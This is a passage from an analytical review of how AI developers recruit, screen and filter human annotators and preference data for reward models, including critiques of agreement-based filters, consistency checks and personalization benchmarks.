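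Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role task by task. A company can decide for itself whether its chatbot should sound excited or neutral, but it needs people with relevant knowledge to check a drug dose. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on community standards, and Coyne would leave politically contested questions to a representative group. By this reasoning, giving all annotators the same entrance exam is a mistake, even if each part of the exam suits some tasks.

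Coyne also criticizes InstructGPT's hiring as inconsistent. Three of its criteria relied on the researchers' judgments, while the question about cultural groups treated candidates as knowing something the researchers didn't. The criticism seems a little harsh, because OpenAI wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and Coyne accepts that a designer can have a policy of following a community's judgments. But a company with that policy should hire people for how well they know those judgments, and 75% agreement with its researchers doesn't measure that.

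The defense is also weaker for evaluation than for training. OpenAI's screened contractors supplied the training data and then did most of the main evaluations, so people hired partly because they shared the researchers' standards judged whether the model met those standards. This is a fair way to check whether a model follows company policy, but a company that wants to know whether users like the model has to ask people it didn't select for agreeing with it. OpenAI did this on a small scale with its unscreened annotators.

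### What companies disclose

In his survey, published in August 2025 and updated that September, Chalkidis graded companies' documentation on ten questions, including how they hired, selected and prepared annotators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered many of the questions in detail in their early papers, but gave much less information, or none, about later models.

He found nothing new from OpenAI about hiring for GPT-4 or its successors. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that outside platforms engage and manage the workers, and describe the kinds of work they do. Google's first Gemini report says the company considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but doesn't say whether these include preference data. He found no information about annotator selection for Llama 3, Llama 4, Google's Gemma models or Alibaba's Qwen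 models. Since 2023, journalists have reported on companies outsourcing this work around the world, mainly to poorer countries. The annotators behind newer models may therefore differ a good deal from the US-based workers who supplied most of Anthropic's comparisons in 2022.

Chalkidis attributes the silence partly to secrecy, but also to companies writing more about new capabilities and increasingly using AI models to produce the judgments that people used to provide. Some recent reports don't say whether the company used human preference data. AI judges don't take hiring tests, but someone at the company still chooses the principles they apply, which Coyne regards as another way of extending the designers' judgment.

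The survey doesn't cover what companies have published since September 2025, but Coyne's 2026 account of how OpenAI and Anthropic choose annotators still relies on their 2022 papers. In those papers, neither company reported a pass rate for its hiring test or separate judgments from people who failed, so an outsider can't calculate the bias from the test.

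## Removing annotators judged unreliable

Developers keep checking annotators after they start work, and remove some of them, because a hiring test can't show whether someone will still be reading carefully at their five-hundredth comparison. The basic case for this is sound, since careless answers make it harder to measure the preferences a developer is interested in.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe carelessness with a simple formula. For each preference pair, an annotator either judges carefully or flips a coin. Let e be the share of careful judgments, and let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers response A. The share of annotators who choose A is then

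e·p + (1 − e)/2

If a share p = 0.7 of annotators prefer A, but only a share e = 0.8 answer by preference and the rest guess at random, 66% choose A instead of 70%. Guessing shrinks the distance from an even split from p − 1/2 to e(p − 1/2), here from 20 points to 16, but never turns a majority into a minority. A Bradley–Terry reward model would estimate a reward gap of 0.66 instead of 0.85.

Guessing does more harm when few people judge each item. With five annotators drawn at random, the majority picks the less popular response about 16% of the time if everyone is careful, and 22% of the time if a fifth of the judgments are guesses.

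The coin flip is also a generous assumption, because careless annotators may favor one answer. Suppose 60% of careful annotators would call a reply harmful, but a fifth of all annotators click "not harmful" on everything. Only 48% of the labels are then "harmful", so the majority label becomes "not harmful". Developers can prevent this in pairwise comparisons by randomizing the order of the responses, since someone who always clicks on the left will then choose each response about half the time. Ratings and yes-or-no labels have no equally simple fix.

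A filter can bias results more than the random guessers it removes if careful annotators with one opinion are more likely to fail it. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 annotators are careful and prefer A by 440 to 360, while the other 200 guess and split evenly. A gets 54% of the raw vote, one point below its 55% among careful annotators. If a filter removes every guesser but also 30% of the careful annotators who prefer B, A's share rises to 63.6%, which is further from 55% than the raw result. If the filter instead removes 30% of the careful annotators who prefer A, B wins by 360 to 308.

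### Attention checks

The safest way to filter annotators is to test them on something unrelated to their opinions. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used this kind of attention check for PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 Americans recruited through Prolific each rated the same 150 prompts. The ratings measured how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to give a helpful answer, from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). Among the prompts, the researchers hid three instructions to give a rating within a certain range, such as 40 to 60. They excluded the 8 of 108 recruits who failed at least one of these checks.

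Some of the eight excluded annotators may have been attentive. If attentive people fail 2.5% of such checks, about 7.3% of them will fail at least one of three, which is nearly the same as the share excluded here (8 of 108, or 7.4%). The same uncertainty applies to larger removals, such as the 350 or more annotators dropped from Meta's dataset. Inattentive annotators can also pass, since someone who ignores a fifth of the items still has at least a 51% chance of reading all three checks.

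*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on crowdworkers which found that genuine annotators can fail attention checks for innocuous reasons. If those reasons are more common in some groups, such as people working in a second language, the checks will remove a larger share of those groups. A developer can test for this by collecting demographic information before the checks, as Li and colleagues did, and comparing those who pass with those who fail. Eight people are too few to reveal a pattern or to distort the average much. Even if their ratings differed from everyone else's by 30 points, excluding them would move the average by only about 2 points.

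### Scoring annotators from their answers

Many projects also judge annotators by their answers to the real questions. The methods below all do this by comparing annotators with one another.

**MACE.** Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced this method, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. It rests on an imagined account of how each label came about:

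1. Every item has one true label, which nobody observes.
2. Each annotator j has a competence θ_j, the probability of trying on any given item.
3. An annotator who tries gives the true label.
4. An annotator who doesn't try draws a label from a personal distribution that has nothing to do with the item. It might always produce "no", or produce every label equally often.

The software starts with random guesses about these quantities. It then alternately estimates the true labels from the current competences and the competences from the estimated labels. It repeats this from many starting points and keeps the solution that makes the observed labels most probable.

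Step 3 puts minority annotators at a disadvantage. The model assumes that everyone who tries gives the true label, so it treats all disagreement as a lack of effort. On a yes-or-no task, a thoughtful annotator might disagree with the inferred truth on 40% of items, equally often in each direction. Under the model, an annotator gives a wrong label on (1 − θ)/2 of the items, so the best-fitting θ is 0.2. Someone who flips a coin for every item gets 0, and someone who always sides with the majority gets 1.

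Hovy and colleagues knew the assumption was unrealistic but made it to keep the model simple. They tested MACE on language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On these tasks, the better version of the method produced competence scores that correlated at 0.90 or more with how often annotators were right. The method becomes a problem when developers apply it to questions without a right answer.

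**Average Cohen's kappa.** Cohen's kappa measures how often two people agree, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An annotator's score is their average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) with everyone else, so it partly measures how many people share their views. Suppose 90 annotators hold one outlook and 10 hold another, and kappa is 0.6 between any two people in the same group and 0.1 between people in different groups. Members of the large group then average about 0.55 and members of the small group about 0.15, even though agreement within each group is equally high. A rule that drops the lowest-scoring tenth would remove the entire small group.

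Such a rule will also appear to work whether or not the annotators it removes are unreliable. Hovy and colleagues point out that deleting the person who agrees least always raises overall agreement, until only one annotator is left, so a developer can't use rising agreement to decide when to stop.

CrowdTruth is a method designed to allow for ambiguous items. It turns each answer into a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. It then calculates two scores for each annotator, one comparing the annotator's list for an item with the sum of everyone else's lists, and the other comparing it with each other annotator's list in turn. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they share no chosen options. The annotator's quality is the product of the two scores.

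If eight others chose "safe" and two chose "unsafe", the sum of their lists is (8, 2). A further vote for "safe" has a similarity of 0.97 with that sum, and a vote for "unsafe" has 0.24. CrowdTruth gives less weight to items on which people disagree, so dissenting on those items lowers an annotator's quality score only slightly. Dissent lowers the score most on items where the majority is nearly unanimous, which is where a small group with a distinct view stands out. The weights can also reinforce each other. As dissenters' quality scores fall, their votes count for less when the software calculates how ambiguous the item is. The item then appears less ambiguous, so dissenting on it lowers their scores even more.

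### A test with known spam annotators

To find out whom these methods remove in practice, Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets that still contained the spam annotators and identified them. Of the 22 datasets they considered, they could use only two. The first was DICES-350, a dataset on the safety of conversational AI, in which 123 people judged the same 350 items on a three-point scale. The original researchers had labeled 19 of the people (15%) as spam annotators. The second was a survey in which 207 MTurk workers answered 16 questions about their working lives on a seven-point scale. Its researchers had labeled 40 of the workers (19%) as spam annotators.

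The team ranked annotators by each method and removed them, starting with the lowest-ranked. At every cutoff, they measured how accurately the method had separated spammers from other annotators. They also measured how varied the remaining labels were, using standard deviation and entropy, which is zero when every label is the same and highest when all labels are equally common. They then compared the remaining labels with those of the annotators who weren't labeled as spam. One comparison used the mean absolute error, the average gap between the two groups' mean ratings of an item.

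On DICES-350, kappa and MACE classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody did, as long as they removed less than about 10% of annotators. Accuracy peaked when they removed the lowest-scoring 2–4%. CrowdTruth quickly became less accurate than removing nobody, and it reduced the variety of labels most. In the MTurk survey, no method was more accurate than removing nobody at any cutoff.

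The last result implies that at least half of the people removed from the MTurk survey were genuine annotators, whatever the cutoff. Removing nobody is already correct about every genuine annotator. A method that removes k people, s of them spam annotators, gains s correct decisions and loses k − s, so it beats removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spam annotators. A developer may not regard the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a filter that discards at least one genuine annotator for each spam annotator it catches is hard to defend.

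The mean absolute error eventually rose for every method as the team removed more annotators. In the MTurk survey, it barely changed while they removed fewer than 5%, and then it climbed. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing less than 5% is safest. DICES-350 has 123 annotators, so this limit allows at most six removals and would leave at least 13 of the 19 spam annotators. In the MTurk survey, at least 30 of the 40 would stay. Following the advice means tolerating most of the spam, because these methods can't remove more of it without also removing people who disagree in good faith.

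### Why spam can look like agreement

Most of the spam annotators in the two datasets were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. The few who stood out, most clearly in DICES-350, had very low entropy because they gave nearly the same answer every time. Genuine annotators varied their answers more because they were responding to differences between items. A method that flags erratic annotators would therefore miss these spammers.

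Fleisig and colleagues confirmed this with simulated spam. All three methods did well at finding annotators who answered at random. They mostly failed to find annotators who always gave the dataset's most common answer, because these annotators agree with other people fairly often. MACE was the exception on DICES-350, where it caught all of them. It failed in the MTurk survey because most questions had the same most common answer, so annotators who always gave that answer matched MACE's estimate of the truth and appeared perfectly competent.

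Kappa's failure here is odd, because someone who gives every item the same answer should rank near the bottom. Under the standard formula, their observed agreement with anyone whose answers vary equals chance agreement, so kappa is exactly zero. When two people both give the same answer to every item, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the result may depend on how the software handled those pairs.

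The spam labels may also be unreliable. The original researchers based them partly on labeling behavior, and because repetitive answers are easy to spot, people who gave such answers may be overrepresented among those labeled as spam. The 5% limit is also only a rough guide because it is based on two datasets, and it could be too strict for a project in which half the workers are bots. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as the time people spend on each item, their record on earlier jobs and test questions with known answers.

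### Annotators who contradict themselves

A developer can avoid penalizing unusual opinions by comparing each annotator's ratings with that person's other ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues take this approach in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. They argue that some ratings don't express a preference. Survey researchers have documented since the 1960s that people often make up an opinion when asked for one they don't have.

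One study flagged pairs of similar items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart, on scales that ran up to 100. In PRISM, it flagged 136 pairs, about 20% of those it examined. Its robustness check used a far larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and flagged 55%. In that pool, 1,388 of 1,396 annotators had at least one inconsistency, so removing every annotator with an inconsistency would remove almost everyone.

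Many of these differences may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved the same response, and a person who gives different scores to different responses isn't contradicting themselves. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 comparisons differed by 15 points or more, but 392 of the 673 involved prompts that the researchers expected people to rate differently, such as two descriptions of animal cruelty, one more graphic than the other.

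The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated the same response from the same model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference. In another 14, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot, depending on what came to mind. For example, a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can easily seem either balanced or evasive, and one person scored it at 87 and later at 54.

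Giving different scores to differently worded versions of a request is weaker evidence that an annotator is unreliable. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The researchers treated the requests as equivalent, but annotators on average rated the first 15 points more harmful, perhaps because it asked for a way to raise the reactor's reactivity while "ignoring alarms".

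### Consistency and harm ratings

The 13-point gap in harm ratings between more and less consistent annotators, which Ghafouri and colleagues found in PluriHarms, comes from a different measure. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings

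The random sets contain as many ratings as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset, and a low ratio means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly. An annotator's ratio correlated with their average harm rating at −0.65, so annotators with low ratios tended to rate prompts as more harmful overall.

A high ratio can be a sign of careful reading, although Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a low one as a sign of real preferences. PluriHarms contains prompts at many levels of harm by design. Someone who gives 5 to a question about how gun background checks work and 100 to a request for a smuggling guide is judging sensibly, but their ratings for crime will vary widely. Someone who gives 95 to anything that mentions guns will have a low ratio and a high average. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect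 a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge by detail.

The limits of the scale are another possible cause. People who rate nearly everything as very harmful have little room to give two prompts ratings 15 points apart, so they would look consistent under the 15-point rule. This argument doesn't apply directly to the ratio, because if someone squeezes all their ratings into half the range, both variances fall by the same proportion and the ratio stays the same.

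However, a ceiling at 100 compresses high ratings more than low ones. In a hypothetical example, an annotator rates five prompts on a severe theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five on a mild theme 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. For both themes, the ratio of variance within the theme to the annotator's overall variance is 0.375. A stricter annotator ranks the prompts in the same order but rates each one 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. The severe theme's ratings become 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and its ratio falls to 0.17. The mild theme's ratio rises to 0.53, because its own variance is unchanged while the overall variance has shrunk. The average of the two ratios falls only slightly, to 0.35.

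So the ceiling could produce some of the negative correlation if severe themes outnumber mild ones, but it could also have little effect or make the correlation less negative. Simulating annotators who differ only in strictness, using the actual mix of prompts, would show how much of the −0.65 correlation the ceiling can explain. Until someone does this, the correlation is weak evidence that permissive ratings are less genuine.

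### How many verdicts change

The claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts also needs correcting. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view on whether it scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

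The headline figure of 18.7% appears to combine the effects of two opposite filters, since the 17 and 11 prompts add up to 28 of the 150. If so, removing the less consistent half of annotators changes the verdict on 17 prompts, or 11.3%.

Even the 11.3% figure wouldn't apply to ordinary chatbot requests, because Li and colleagues chose prompts to provoke disagreement and designed 64% of them to fall near the middle of the harm range. A small shift in the average can change the verdict on a borderline prompt, but not on a clearly harmless one. The simulated filter also removed half of the annotators, far more than the 5% that Fleisig and colleagues consider safe.

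### A filter that demographics can't reveal

Comparing the demographics of the people kept and removed would probably not reveal this kind of bias in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency ratio from 14 characteristics, including age, race, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures, and none was a significant predictor at the 5% level. With 97 annotators, they couldn't rule out small effects, but moderate or large ones are unlikely.

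Some of the same characteristics do predict how harmful people think the prompts are. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online toxicity or who used social media more frequently gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Together, these traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, because most of the variation comes from the prompts. A filter on the inconsistency ratio could therefore leave the mix of ages, races and political views almost unchanged while making the remaining group noticeably stricter. Demographic balance after filtering doesn't rule out selection bias, so a developer has to compare the judgments themselves.

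There is also evidence that the differences between these annotators are more than noise. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to predict people's ratings. Its average error was about 19 points when it was given examples of the same person's other ratings, and 25 when it was given ratings averaged over many people. Some of this improvement may come from learning how high a person tends to rate, but filtering for consistency would also change how high the remaining annotators tend to rate.

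### When removal is warranted

Fleisig and colleagues worry about losing genuine disagreement, while Ghafouri and colleagues worry about treating made-up answers as preferences. These positions are compatible because disagreeing with other people is different from disagreeing with oneself. A minority annotator who gives the same unpopular answer twice would score badly on kappa but perfectly on a repeated question. For subjective tasks, this is a strong reason to prefer repeated questions to kappa.

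Liu and colleagues, who proposed the careless-annotator formula, also show that repeating questions can be far more efficient than checking annotators against an expert. If a careful annotator and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring A on every pair, they will agree 58% of the time. If the annotator guesses on a fifth of the pairs, agreement falls only to 56.4%. It would take roughly 10,000 checks to tell the two cases apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction. With repeated questions, if a careful annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs does so 86% of the time. About 110 repeats are enough to distinguish them.

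Most projects would include fewer repeats than that. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per annotator, with at least 20 other items between the two appearances of a repeated item. Under the same assumptions, requiring 18 matching answers out of 20 would catch almost everyone who always guesses. But it would also remove about 8% of fully careful annotators and keep about 45% of those who guess on a fifth of the pairs. With so few repeats, a developer can justify removing someone who appears to be guessing all the time, but not someone who falls slightly short of the threshold.

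Repeated questions don't catch annotators who always give the same answer, such as "no", because their answers are consistent. Fleisig and colleagues found these spam annotators the easiest to identify. For preference pairs, the developer can swap the order of the two responses the second time, so that someone who always clicks on the left contradicts themselves. For ratings, the developer needs questions with known answers at both ends of the scale. PluriHarms included three plainly harmful prompts, which annotators rated 92 on average, and three plainly harmless ones, which they rated 7 on average.

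Liu and colleagues assume that all careful annotators are equally likely to contradict themselves, but a careful annotator who finds two answers equally good may choose differently each time. Suppose 40% of people firmly prefer A, 20% firmly prefer B and 40% have no preference. If those with no preference choose at random, A gets 60% of the votes. Removing them raises A's share to 67%, which is correct for people who have a preference but exaggerates how much the whole population favors A. Offering a "no preference" option would record the indifference without removing these annotators.

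Ghafouri and colleagues found a continuous range of inconsistency ratios, with no clear split between good and bad annotators, so any cutoff for removing people is somewhat arbitrary. Consistency also depends on what annotators are rating. Of the 44 cases in which PRISM annotators contradicted themselves about an identical response, 18 involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk. The person who gave a reply to "Hello" three different scores may have had firm views about medical advice or religion, and removing greetings from the dataset instead of removing that person would preserve those views.

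## Filtering comparisons by how much people disagree

Developers who train reward models often drop comparisons on which annotators disagree, because they treat disagreement as a sign of error. Researchers who test personalization often keep only comparisons that look disputed, because a single model for all users can already predict preferences that everyone shares.

### How HelpSteer filters disagreement

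Nvidia has published two preference datasets with unusually detailed filtering rules. For the first, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 US-based annotators rated responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Three people rated each response. If their ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. The average of 3.41 annotators per sample implies that about a fifth of samples needed the extra ratings. The annotation vendor also removed ratings by annotators who often disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped samples whose remaining ratings differed by more than 2 points.

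That last rule removed about 10% of samples. Across all stages, the vendor and the team discarded roughly half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after the last filter. Some of the first increase may be a real improvement, because Nvidia clarified its guidelines during the process. But discarding the ratings that agree least raises agreement automatically, just as removing annotators does. With only two options, at least three of any five answers must match, so five people tossing coins would appear to agree perfectly if only three matching answers were kept. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but it remains.

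Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied similar rules to choices between two responses. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, with three to five judging each comparison. They used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team then processed the ratings in five steps:

1. It dropped any comparison for which someone had marked neither response as valid.
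2. It kept the three ratings that agreed most.
3. It dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than 2 points, on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something.
4. It averaged the three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number.
5. It left comparisons with a result of 0 out of reward-model training.

Together, these steps limit the reward model's training data to comparisons in which the three remaining annotators chose the same response. If three ratings fall on both sides of zero but differ by no more than 2, each must be −1 or 1. Their average is then −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to 0, so the comparison is excluded. Some of the comparisons that remain originally had annotators who preferred the other response. For example, ratings of −2, −2, −2, 2 and 2 enter the training data as a unanimous −2.

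The final dataset has a kappa of 0.890, which Wang and colleagues attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering. Because they calculated kappa after filtering, it doesn't measure how much the original annotators agreed.

Dropping ties probably removes a larger share of the reward model's comparisons in languages other than English than of those in English. In the multilingual part of HelpSteer3, about a fifth of the dataset, ratings cluster around 0, while those for general, science and coding questions cluster around −2 and 2. The multilingual annotators worked for a different vendor, which may have encouraged milder ratings.

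### Why annotators disagree

Dropping disputed comparisons removes useful data when annotators disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets and found many such reasons. Annotators disagreed about how long a response should be, how to format it and which kind of user it should suit. Some choices were a matter of taste. They also disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request and which of two refusals was better.

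Pooled preference data tend to favor longer responses, but individuals often disagree about length. Dropping disputed comparisons therefore removes some of the variation that personalized models need.

### What cleaning gains

Cleaning can still improve a model by the usual measures. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They applied each method to four datasets and trained a small Llama 3 model on the cleaned data using direct preference optimization. A separate reward model scored the trained model's responses, and GPT-4o compared them with those of a model trained on uncleaned data.

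Most cleaning methods were unreliable. By a count of the published scores, they raised the average reward in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. One method raised it on all four datasets. It scores each comparison with six public reward models and removes it if more than half prefer the response the annotator rejected. The gain was large on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, where the average reward rose from 6.3 to 8.5. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, it rose only from 4.11 to 4.25. The method also raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset.

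Removing suspect comparisons usually worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that this method had flagged, and many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request for product descriptions without product data. Removing comparisons with such prompts is unlikely to discard anyone's considered view.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filtered Anthropic's preference data with a single reward model. For each pair of answers, they calculated the reward gap, |r(A) − r(B)|, and kept the pairs with the largest gaps. A small gap means the reward model predicts a nearly even split in people's preferences. Lin and colleagues then trained new reward models on the pairs they kept, used those models to fine-tune chatbots, and had GPT-4 compare the chatbots' answers with those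 that annotators had chosen.

| Model | Win rate with all data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs kept) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% kept) |

Each win rate is based on 512 prompts, so the margins of error are about 3 to 4 points. Choosing the best of several subset sizes also slightly inflates the filtered results, but the random subsets had the same advantage.

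The theoretical argument for this filter is weaker than the results. Most pairs in such datasets have only one label. Let p, at least 0.5, be the share of people who would choose the more popular response. Lin and colleagues treat the label as if it always named that response, so that it overstates the response's support by 1 − p. The average squared error is then

E[(1 − p)²] = Var(p) + (1 − E[p])²

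multiplied by a term that depends on the reward gaps. This error is smallest when nearly everyone agrees on every pair. In practice, though, some labels name the less popular response, so a reward model trained on many similar pairs can still learn how people are split. More data therefore reduces the error without any filter.

The reward models trained on filtered data predicted about the same share of annotators' choices as the others, but they were more confident, assigning a higher average probability to the chosen response. Perhaps the larger reward gaps gave reinforcement learning a stronger signal. Keeping less than half of the data generally lowered the win rates again, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning "a relatively simplified preference".

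### Why the tests don't show the cost

A test set filtered by the same rule as the training data omits the comparisons on which filtering is most likely to do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 test comparisons are clear and 200 are disputed. A reward model trained on all the data predicts 90% of the clear choices and 60% of the disputed ones, while one trained on filtered data predicts 92% and 50%. The first model is more accurate over all 1,000 comparisons, by 84.0% to 83.6%, but the second is more accurate on a filtered test with only the clear comparisons, by 92% to 90%. HelpSteer2's validation set has this problem because it is a random 5% of the filtered data.

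PrefCleanBench avoids that problem by scoring new responses, but its judges aren't asked to consider who the user is. If a fifth of users want short answers and cleaning removes their choices, a judge that scores detailed answers higher will record an improvement. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models and got similar results, although one came from the same family as a model used for cleaning. They also found that GPT-4o agreed well with human judgments on 50 prompts from Anthropic's data, which supports using it to estimate typical preferences but can't show how cleaning affected people with unusual ones. They acknowledge that they had no way to count correct labels removed by mistake, and that cleaning might remove minority viewpoints.

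Even if the test keeps disputed comparisons, the developer needs individual people's choices, including those of the dissenters. If each comparison has only the majority's label, a model that always sides with the majority will get a perfect score.

### When several answers are acceptable

A preference pair records a winner even when people would be happy with either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Malaysians whether each of three responses was acceptable, rather than which was best. The final data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and working life. Three people judged the responses to each prompt.

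On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three people accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. If only one response could be labeled the winner, the second would be recorded as losing even though two people accepted it.

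The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses. They accepted 65% overall. If each judgment were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have at least two majority-supported responses, so the figure isn't evidence of distinct cultural groups with different standards. The sample was also small and selected, since the researchers chose 44 of 53 volunteers and kept only 20 after checking for completed tasks, data quality and usable records.

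The study shows why a split vote can be hard to interpret. The votes can look the same whether most people would accept either response or each half of the annotators finds the other half's choice unacceptable. Dropping the comparison does little harm in the first case, but in the second it removes a serious conflict from the data.

### PersonalRewardBench keeps the disputed comparisons

Comparisons on which everyone agrees are of little use for testing personalization. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, therefore built a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench from the comparisons they considered most personal. They started with PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and applied three filters:

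1. **User filter.** They kept users with at least five preference pairs, to have enough for both a history and a test.
2. **Taste filter.** GPT-4o-mini decided whether reasonable people could disagree about which response was better. The researchers labeled 100 examples by hand and improved the prompt until the model's accuracy rose from 77% to 83%.
3. **Difficulty filter.** Five language models predicted each choice twice, with the responses in both orders. The researchers removed comparisons on which all five models were right.

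| After this step | Chatbot Arena users | Chatbot Arena pairs | PRISM users | PRISM pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 13,383 | 33,000 | 1,396 | 68,371 |
| User filter | 1,004 | 10,092 | 1,294 | 52,580 |
| Taste filter | 353 | 3,927 | 734 | 26,663 |
| Difficulty filter | 131 | 1,338 | 720 | 16,705 |

Ryan and colleagues also give the final number of PRISM users as 723, the same number they divided into training, validation and test groups. About half of PRISM's users therefore remain, compared with 1% of Chatbot Arena's. The first filter removed most of the Arena users, and later filters removed more. The remaining Arena users had an average of 10 or 11 pairs after every step, which suggests that the researchers reapplied the five-pair minimum each time.

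The last two filters are imperfect measures of taste. With at most 100 labeled examples, the margin of error on the 83% accuracy is at least 7 points. The difficulty filter was meant to remove comparisons in which one response was nonsense, and it should do that well. But because the models could predict the user's choice, it also removed a request for films like the video game Factorio, which is surely a matter of taste. Ryan and colleagues also wanted to catch comparisons in which the user had chosen the nonsense response, but the rule as described would keep them, since all five models would presumably get them wrong.

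### An ordinary reward model does best

The researchers used the benchmark to test SynthesizeMe, a method that turns a user's earlier choices into a prompt. A language model first guesses why the user made each choice, and the method discards explanations that lead to wrong predictions about the user's other choices. The model then writes a short description of the user, and the method adds a few past choices as examples, also selected by how well they predict the user's other choices.

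The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested with every method. GPO, VPL and PAL are earlier personalized reward models. The ordinary reward model receives no information about the user. Each score is the percentage of choices predicted correctly, with a 95% interval.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, not personalized | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 52.8 ± 1.2 |
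| Language-model judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6 ± 4.0 | 55.2 ± 1.3 |
| GPO | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 56.5 ± 1.2 |
| VPL | 54.9 ± 5.7 | 58.2 ± 1.8 |
| PAL | 56.7 ± 5.8 | 54.2 ± 1.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |
| Ordinary reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7 ± 5.3 | 62.7 ± 1.7 |

SynthesizeMe helped the language-model judge but made no clear difference when added to the ordinary reward model. The ordinary reward model alone beat all three earlier personalized reward models by at least 11 points on Chatbot Arena and 6 on PRISM.

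This doesn't prove that personalization is useless, because the ordinary model had more training data. Ryan and colleagues could train it on the unfiltered datasets, including the test users' earlier choices, because it doesn't need a history for each user. The earlier personalized models apparently learned only from filtered data. So the ordinary model's advantage may come partly from thousands of people whom the benchmark excludes, whose choices seem to have helped predict those of the people who remained.

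The Arena intervals for the language-model judges are probably too narrow. All the Arena scores are consistent with a test of 284 comparisons, with each judge apparently scored on both orders of the responses. A judge's two answers about the same comparison aren't independent, so they provide less information than answers about two different comparisons.

### How the filter changes the apparent gain

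Removing easy comparisons lowers every model's accuracy and can make personalization look more valuable. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, and a shared model and a personalized one both predict the 700 easy ones correctly. On the 300 disputed ones, the shared model is right 55% of the time and the personalized one 65%. Personalization then raises accuracy by 3 points on the full dataset, from 86.5% to 89.5%, but by 10 points if only the disputed comparisons are kept. When personalization doesn't change accuracy on the removed comparisons, the measured gain equals the overall gain divided by the share of comparisons kept.

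As with the benchmark limited to heavy users, the measured gain would stay the same even if personalization did harm on the excluded comparisons.

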